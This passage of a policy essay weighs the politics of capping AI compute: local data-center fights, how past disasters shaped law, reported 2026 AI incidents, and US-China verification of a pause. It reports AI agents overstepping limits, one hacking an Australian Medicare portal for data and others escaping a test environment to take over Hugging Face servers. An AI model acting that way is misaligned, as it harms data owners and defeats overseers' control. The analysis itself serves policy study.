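Electricity is the most common complaint. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to ensure that enough power plants will be available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

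The industry can reply that a large new customer sometimes lowers everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed cost of power lines. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. A new customer lowers other customers' bills when the grid has spare capacity, but raises them when utilities must build more.

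Residents also worry about water, noise and farmland. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cites a desire for local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years before the midterms. Others resent subsidies such as Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost the state $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

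The opponents are unusually mixed. More than 230 environmental and community groups called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has wanted to let local governments refuse data centers. By spring 2026 there were 833 local opposition groups in 49 states, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in Q1* (Stan, 2026). The supporters are the technology companies, most utilities, the Trump administration and many local officials who want the tax revenue. Some business groups are in between. In *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), Lindsey Short of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed a proposed statewide ban but said that opponents' frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

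Unions are divided over AI according to the work their members do. The building unions' national federation has welcomed data centers. The Teamsters, whose members drive trucks, have campaigned for laws requiring a human in heavy self-driving vehicles, and National Nurses United has protested against AI in hospitals. The Teamsters and the nurses have mostly tried to restrict how employers use AI, and have been less concerned with where companies build data centers. Since the nurses and the building unions both belong to the AFL-CIO, its leaders have good reason to campaign for workplace rules and avoid taking sides on a construction halt. Democrats who depend on union support may do the same.

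### Whether this pressure could carry a compute cap

A local ban often sends a developer elsewhere. Suppose companies plan 100 data centers, local bans stop 30, and the companies build 24 of those in other counties. The country still gets 94, so the bans reduce construction by only 6 percent. If bans became so common that companies could move only ten of the 30, the reduction would be 20 percent. None of the three counts shows how many projects moved, so the effect on compute is unknown. A national moratorium would stop companies from moving projects to other counties, but they could still build abroad or put better chips in existing buildings.

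New York's limit also happens to restrict the size of clusters, though loosely. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a 50-megawatt site can run about 36,000 of them. The MIRI draft would require a license-like registration for any cluster of more than sixteen H100s, and sixteen need only about 22 kilowatts. A company could connect three sites just under New York's threshold and reach Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, 50 megawatts would support 2.7 times as much computing after three years.

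Companies could also satisfy many opponents by paying more, without slowing down. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion, lasts six years and uses electricity priced at $80 per megawatt-hour. The electricity would cost about $700 million a year and the building and chips about $6.7 billion, so doubling the price of power would raise yearly costs by just under a tenth. Microsoft has already promised to pay electricity rates that cover its data centers' costs and not to ask for local property tax breaks. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Hochul's wider plan would make developers contribute to grid upgrades, which suggests that even New York may be moving towards charging developers to build rather than banning construction permanently.

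The campaign does help supporters of compute limits in other ways. Moving a project takes time, and a delay of a few months is expensive when chips last six years. The campaign also partly solves the problem Olson identified, because the noise and bills from a data center affect particular people, who have a strong reason to attend meetings and collect signatures. Once they are organized, campaigners can ask them to support other limits. Politicians are also learning that they can vote to stop an AI project and win the next election, which they could not have known in 2023.

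Residents and AI developers want opposite kinds of limit. Larsen and Dean's cap on research would not help a data center's neighbors, because it would not reduce the site's power use. The neighbors would prefer a freeze on construction, which would cost Nvidia and the building unions far more. Supporters of a research limit might win over the industry by offering faster permits for power plants and data centers, but that would turn 833 local groups against them.

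## What crises can and cannot change

Residents who oppose data centers build pressure slowly, one county at a time. Many supporters of compute limits expect an AI disaster to change within weeks what voters demand and what companies can block. Disasters have sometimes done this in other industries, but governments usually responded with a proposal drafted beforehand, and often adopted only its mildest part.

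### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on solutions, and elections and shifts in public mood change who has power. These processes run more or less independently, and policy can change a lot when they briefly line up. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one. Advocates then have to attach a solution they already have to the new problem, because there is rarely time to invent one.

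Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters themselves, which he called focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that worse could follow, and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland found that their effect depends heavily on which groups are already organized. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. Environmental groups were ready to use the accident, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

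Windows for policy change also close. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, lists the usual reasons: attention moves on, the threatened interests regroup, or a new crisis begins.

In the bargaining condition for buying an opponent's consent, a disaster lowers *q*, the opponent's chance of blocking the rule. But the opponent can limit this effect by delaying the vote until attention fades. Suppose a disaster cuts the chance of blocking from 90 percent to 30 percent for a few months, and the opponent has an 80 percent chance of delaying the vote until it returns to 90 percent. The opponent's overall chance of blocking the rule is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 percent, only 12 percentage points lower than before the disaster.

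### What earlier disasters changed

In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to lower drug prices and make manufacturers prove their drugs worked. By June 1962 its opponents had stripped out most of it. On July 15 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies, nearly all abroad. Congress then passed the bill without a recorded vote against it. The final version required proof of effectiveness but left out the measures on patents and prices, which Kefauver had wanted most and the industry had fought hardest.

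The test ban of 1963 has a similar history. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides, they gave up on banning underground tests, which would have required inspections. Their treaty banned nuclear tests only in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The United States has carried out more tests since the treaty than before it.

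The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its existing powers to stop licensing reactors for almost a year and tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. But that November the House voted down a six-month halt to new construction permits.

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 was far worse and spread fallout across Europe. Governments quickly agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the necessary experts and the Soviet Union as a member. One convention requires countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbors, and the other makes it easier to send help, but neither limits how many reactors a country may build.

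Germany adopted the strictest rule of all, after an accident in another country. Within days of the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government shut the oldest German reactors for three months. They never reopened, and that June parliament voted to end nuclear power by 2022. The vote in effect restored a phase-out that Germany had enacted in 2002 and Merkel had loosened only months before the accident. Supporters of an AI pause could cite the reactor closures as a temporary halt that became permanent, but no country has an earlier compute cap to restore.

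The German decision may also have done more harm than good. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that the phase-out cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power. Defenders of the phase-out give more weight to the small chance of a catastrophic accident.

COVID-19 is Chatham House's main example of alarm that led to little international cooperation. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet countries blamed one another, argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. Much of the most important guidance in the agreement they eventually reached is non-binding.

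| Event | What governments adopted | Time taken | Effect on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide story, July 1962 | US law requiring proof that new drugs work | 87 days | Drug sales kept growing |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Ban on all but underground nuclear tests | 9 months | Testing moved underground |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Stricter US safety rules, no ban | About a year | No new reactor approved for construction until 2012 |
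| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions on warning and assistance | 5 months | Italy closed its reactors after a referendum |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | German law ending nuclear power | 111 days | Last German reactors closed in 2023 |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic agreement with weak duties | Over 5 years | Vaccine makers gained |

A disaster can lead to a far stricter law without hurting an industry's sales, and American drug companies prospered under one. An industry can also lose its market without much change in the law. This happened to American reactor builders, although Congress never banned reactors, and Three Mile Island was only part of the reason. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, largely because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive.

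Something similar could happen to compute. If an accident frightened customers, insurers or lenders, developers might buy fewer chips even without a cap. But no one could hold spending at the lower level, and it would rise again as soon as confidence returned.

### The alarms of 2026

On June 19, an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal at another and retrieved some there. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but told Australia only on September 10, 83 days after it happened, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.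 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

In July other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later admitted that early signals could have prompted a faster response. The breach led to OpenAI's first training pause, which lasted two weeks and covered only some of the work, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

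On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 100 million views in a few days. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) notes that better-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had given warnings before with much less effect on Congress. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied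 that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Their proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a special committee on AI (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). But the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centers. But one Democrat, the party's senior member on a House committee, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

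The Senate came closest to acting on September 29, when Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards and get access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were at immediate risk.

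Republican Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges and an answer to the growing number of state laws. These are reasonable objections to a bill that senators had not debated, and Cruz was working on his own bill. But Republicans had made similar complaints about state laws well before the incidents. The same day, President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with AI executives, on terms that Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

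Australia did more. In September its government was considering mandatory breach reporting and closer oversight of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On November 10 it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review, including one for a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. It plans to legislate in 2027.

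Australia's plan and Warner's bill go as far as testing, the second rung on the ladder from reporting to a ban. Neither would limit anyone's compute, though a regulator that enforced its standards strictly enough could in practice keep a model off the market. By December 4, 87 days after Coxon's post, Congress had enacted no limit on frontier AI. The same number of days separated the thalidomide story from a signed law.

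Kingdon's scheme helps explain why. The alarms made AI a much more visible problem, and solutions were available, including the ban and pause that Sanders and Casar proposed. But the politics had not changed. Trump and Republican leaders in Congress opposed mandatory rules, and an election was eight weeks away. Another window will open when the new Congress begins in January, although the president will still have his veto.

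The 2026 incidents also embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already asking for limits, rather than Nvidia or the White House, which could block them. The thalidomide story, by contrast, made it hard for the drug industry to resist Kefauver's bill. When a scandal did involve Nvidia in November, the long-delayed bills on chip exports gained new support within weeks.

How officials described the breaches also mattered. OpenAI's email to Australia called the problem a "security vulnerability", and the cybersecurity staff who first handled it looked for a flaw to fix. If an incident looks like hacking, the obvious remedies are better defenses and faster reporting. A compute cap makes sense only to someone who thinks the model was too capable to be safe. Australia also had no control over the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. The United States did, but it had suffered less obvious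 harm.

### Whether to count on a warning shot

A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes the hopeful case that pauses and compulsory oversight, which look politically impossible now, may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* warns against waiting for such events and tells campaigners to win people over through petitions, volunteers and awkward conversations. One reader replied that campaigners should hope instead for windows of opportunity, which need not involve anyone getting hurt.

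The event might be too ambiguous to persuade anyone. In the 2026 incidents, for example, someone already worried about AI could see models escaping human control, while a skeptic could see badly secured tests and no one seriously hurt. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* doubts that people can still hear a warning when their sources of information are so poor. Campaigners also have to decide which events to treat as warnings. *The AI Safety community* points out that if they sound the alarm after every minor incident, people may stop listening, but if they wait for a major one, they may act too late.

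Delay would also weaken a compute cap. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 2.3 (3^0.75) in nine months, the time between the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban. A FLOP limit drafted right after a disaster would therefore be less than half as strict if it took effect nine months later.

A large enough disaster could make governments act fast and badly. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks. A year later, it authorized a war against Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* argues that an AI catastrophe might similarly empower people with extreme plans that have little to do with what went wrong, and that they might execute those plans terribly. Officials could take over the leading developers and race harder, or keep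 the most powerful models for themselves.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favors restraint but worries that international limits could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian states or cause a backlash without improving safety. He thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. He therefore wants governments to start "building the brakes" now, so that they could slow AI if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

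Supporters of compute limits can prepare three things before a crisis. The first is a plan, because, as *The Pre-Positioning Problem* notes, groups with refined proposals have a disproportionate influence on the laws written afterward. Supporters also need measuring tools, such as the audited records of chip use that Larsen and Dean propose, because a government cannot enforce a cap on compute it does not measure. Finally, they need legal powers that officials can use immediately.

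A crisis can lead to a quick pause when regulators already have the power to impose one. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the others keep flying. After a second crash in March 2019, the American regulator grounded the model within three days, without needing a new law. The planes stayed grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had fixed the fault, which was the condition for ending the pause. Stock exchanges prepared their pauses in advance. After the market crash of October 1987, they agreed to halt trading automatically whenever prices fell by a set amount, and the rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

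A standby limit on compute should also be easier to pass than an immediate one. If the limit had a 10 percent chance of ever taking effect, a company that would lose $100 billion under it would have an expected loss of $10 billion, and much less reason to fight it. The difficulty is choosing the trigger. If the decision is left to an official, one who opposes limits could decline to use the power, as Trump probably would. An automatic trigger avoids that problem but requires a measure of danger that everyone accepts, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot yet agree on a measure of capability.

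On balance, the case for preparing is stronger than the case for waiting, because in every example of a quick and useful response, most of the work was done before the disaster. But the preparations that are easiest to get adopted, such as testing and incident reports, may also be the only measures that result from the next crisis.

### Different crises, different enemies

| Crisis | Who would turn against AI companies | What they would probably ask for | Likely effect on compute |
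|---|---|---|---|
| Accident involving an AI agent | Victims, customers, insurers | Testing, liability, withdrawal of the model | Small, unless other models share the fault |
| Misuse, such as a biological attack | Security agencies, both parties in Congress | Limits on access and on open weights | Small |
| Mass job loss | Unions, displaced workers, governors | Taxes, income support, rules requiring human workers | Moderate, if use falls |
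| Crash in AI investment | Shareholders, lenders | Less spending, perhaps a rescue | Large but temporary |
| Military shock | Few; most would blame the rival country | More chips, tighter export controls | Probably faster growth |

An accident is the most likely route to a pause, but the pause might cover only the model involved. When regulators grounded one model of aircraft, the rest of the industry kept flying. A single faulty AI model would invite the same response, and its developer's competitors would keep selling theirs. A general halt would become much more plausible if several companies' models failed in the same way, as the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggested they could.

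A crisis caused by misuse would unite politicians more easily, because almost nobody defends helping terrorists. It would mainly hurt developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights. Large developers that keep their weights private might even gain from the new rules.

Job losses would come gradually, so they would lack the suddenness of Birkland's focusing events. They would affect far more voters, though, and the anger could last for years. Workers would have more reason to oppose the use of AI than its training, so their opposition would support Calero's tax on using the most capable models better than it would support a cap on research. A government that came to depend on AI taxes to support the unemployed might then resist limits that reduced the revenue.

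A fall in AI investment would cut chip purchases faster than any law, and AI companies would have less to spend on lobbying. But politicians would want to save the remaining jobs, so they would be unlikely to add a compute cap. New competitors could also enter the market by buying cheap chips from bankrupt owners.

A financial crisis caused by AI systems would be different. Chatham House lists markets frozen by cascading AI failures as one form an AI crisis could take. It also argues that crises that hurt all major powers equally offer the best chance of comprehensive rules, as in 2008. Congress passed its main banking reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Continuing unemployment and foreclosures probably kept reform politically possible for that long.

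Military shocks can lead countries either to race or to show restraint. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and within ten months the United States had created NASA to catch up. Few Americans wanted to slow rocket research when a rival seemed to be ahead. The Cuban missile crisis five years later convinced both governments that a war could destroy them both, and a treaty followed. If China unveiled a superior AI weapon, Washington would almost certainly want more compute, but a near-disaster that neither country's military could control might make both countries consider having less.

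## Whether the United States and China could agree

Even two badly frightened governments would need terms that powerful people in both countries could accept. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with a foreign government at one table and with their own legislators, generals and companies at another. He called the deals that could win approval at home a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

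Suppose negotiators rate inspections of AI data centers from 0 (none) to 10 (anywhere, at any time). If the Senate would reject anything below 7 and the Chinese military would block anything above 5, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one. A concession on something else, such as tariffs, might raise the Chinese limit to 7. Putnam also noticed that a small win-set (the range of deals that would be accepted at home) can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the people at home will accept nothing less. An American president can use the Senate this way more convincingly than Xi Jinping can use a legislature that the Communist Party controls.

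### Who could sink a pause

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so Democrats would need 11 Republican votes, as they would to override a veto. A Republican president who wanted the treaty could win those votes much more easily. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans are more willing to accept conciliation with a rival from a hawkish president than from a dovish one. Trump is the main obstacle to a domestic compute limit, but if he wanted an international one, he may be better placed than a Democratic successor to win approval for it.

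A president could also avoid a Senate vote by making a political commitment instead of a treaty. Barack Obama did this with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, but Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018, and Chinese negotiators would remember that when deciding whether to rely on a similar commitment.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would resist inspections of their secret data centers and limits on military AI. Nvidia would fight a pause that cut its sales, unless the deal also reopened the Chinese market. Frontier developers might accept a pause that also bound their Chinese rivals, but they would worry about Chinese inspectors seeing their code.

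In Beijing, the standing committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties, but Xi Jinping and a few other party leaders make the decision. The military and the Ministry of State Security have the same reasons as their American counterparts to keep inspectors out. Huawei and SMIC, which design and make Chinese AI chips, would dislike a freeze that came before they caught up with Nvidia and TSMC. Chinese companies have fewer ways to block a deal than American ones. But outsiders know little about how much the military or the ministries could delay a deal, and Xi could abandon it without a vote.

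Some third countries could also weaken a pause. Inspectors would need Taiwan's help to count chips as they leave TSMC's factories. Taiwan would want its chip orders to continue, but above all it would want assurance that the United States was not trading Taiwan's security for a pause. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, reported that a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion in September, although Heritage expected no major change in policy.

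The Dutch government, which licenses exports of ASML's machines, would probably ask for ASML to keep its servicing business and for a say in rules that the United States and China might otherwise write without it. The United Arab Emirates is building a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough to power about 3.5 million H100s. It would want an exemption or compensation, because a pause could leave much of the campus idle. If the Emirates stayed out of the agreement, someone could use the campus for a forbidden training run. The United States would have some leverage over the Emirates, since the campus depends on American chips.

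### What the governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, and Chinese state media called the exchanges candid and constructive (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

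The Washington visit produced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses the term AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

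During a future pause, a government that spotted suspicious activity could use the incident channel to ask about it before restarting its own program. But the channel does not limit what either country may build.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that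 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

China says the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance together. This leaves room for a compute limit but doesn't propose one. Calling for restraint is also easier for the country that is behind. Chinese commentators also suspect American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race.

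Suspicion like this can shrink a win-set. In the 1980s, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep nuclear cuts. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it was fair or good for the United States, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to neutral analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

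Those figures suggest that a third country could help by presenting the proposal. In September British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On November 30 he set out a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). He hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to win support for it. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 27–28, 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). The G20 also works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact.

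The dialogue, the incident channel, the Shenzhen talks and the Manchester Compact would not limit anyone's compute. The compact's incident reports and safety checks belong on the two lowest rungs of the ladder from reporting to a ban.

### Would restraint let China win?

Many opponents of limits say an American pause would let China take the lead. If advanced AI brings decisive military power, coming second could be dangerous, and a Chinese government that got ahead might have little reason to stop. The size of this danger depends partly on how long the American lead would last.

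Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a leader and a follower, shows why a paused leader can stay ahead longer than its lead suggests. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops and the follower's own research adds *a* a month, the follower catches up after

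*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead when it stops, and the follower is gaining 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that rate the follower would catch up in six months, which is the leader's raw lead. But as the gap shrinks, the follower has less to copy, so its gains slow to 10 points a month when the gap is 50 and to less than 5 when the gap is 10. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice the raw lead.

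This supports the argument, often made in reply to the China objection, that slowing American labs also slows Chinese copying. But Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and calculated from them that diffusion must supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share for China, and a follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

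The same uncertainty affects a slowdown that stops short of a pause. In Gan's model, a leader keeps its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could without copying. With the 81 percent figure, American developers would need to spend only about 0.9 percent of their compute on capabilities research, so Larsen and Dean's 15 percent limit would easily preserve the lead. But if Chinese developers could advance at 71 percent of the American pace without copying, the Americans would need to spend about 25 percent, and under a 15 percent limit China would eventually overtake them. Better evidence about how Chinese developers make progress could therefore settle much of this argument.

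Some domestic rules could also make the race more dangerous. Gan uses a scenario in which an unrestrained race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, lowers this to 29 percent. But a rule that makes developers use older models for AI research, like the nine-month delay the AI Futures Project suggested, raises the risk from 80 to 87 percent. That rule slows the leader most near the end, which lets the follower catch up when its models are most dangerous. The leader's pause lowers the risk to 29 percent only if the first country to reach the final stage can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the risk after the pause is 94 percent.

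The China objection is therefore weak against an American slowdown that is short or leaves plenty of compute for research. It is strong against a unilateral pause of more than about a year, and perhaps against one of about six months. A pause by both countries would answer the objection, provided each could detect cheating by the other.

### Why a mutual pause has a clock

Gan models the decision to cheat as a prisoner's dilemma. These are each country's payoffs before it pays for monitoring:

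| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If monitoring finds a violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheat caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

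2.5 ≥ (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + *e*^(−*mw*) × 3.2,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough.

Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. The most monitoring either will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Together, the two conditions require a response time of at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

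The later a secret program starts during the pause, the less time it needs to catch up. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed doubles every year.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it (a race pays 1.0) |
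|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. Gan's other cases show how much the date depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
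|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The time to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower keeps pace without copying | Never starts |

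Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The result also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind and still reach the final stage first. Even when the pause can hold, the two countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too.

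The need for domestic ratification, Putnam's second table, makes agreement harder. A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a calculating government, but few senators would accept a deal under which 68 percent of breakouts would succeed. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would accept gives a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. If the Senate insisted on better than even odds, no agreement would be possible in Gan's example.

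Freezing the number of chips would remove this time limit, which exists because compute keeps growing. But a freeze could also cost chip suppliers more than any other restriction. Supporters would have to choose between a pause that is easier to pass domestically and one that lasts longer internationally.

### What inspectors would need to see

Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the secrets it would expose. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also show its rival where to attack.

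*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses most of the measures below. The table starts with those governments would probably find easiest to accept.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Who would resist most |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centers are | Almost nobody; both countries already watch each other |
| Counting chips at factories | How many new chips exist | Chipmakers, especially in China |
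| Location trackers on chips | Where chips go after sale | Chinese security agencies, if the chips are American |
| Checks inside commercial data centers | Whether chips are training new models | Developers with trade secrets |
| Regular interviews with researchers | Whether a secret project exists | Scientists and both countries' security services |
| Visits to military and intelligence sites | Whether the state is hiding chips | Both militaries |

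China might see location trackers on chips as a security risk. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Trackers that Chinese engineers helped to design might cause less alarm.

Visits to military sites are the hardest measure to accept, but they are also among the most necessary, because a government could comply fully in its commercial data centers while training a forbidden model on an army base. Barnett points out that secret sites are a problem for an honest government too, since it must prove that they contain no significant untracked compute.

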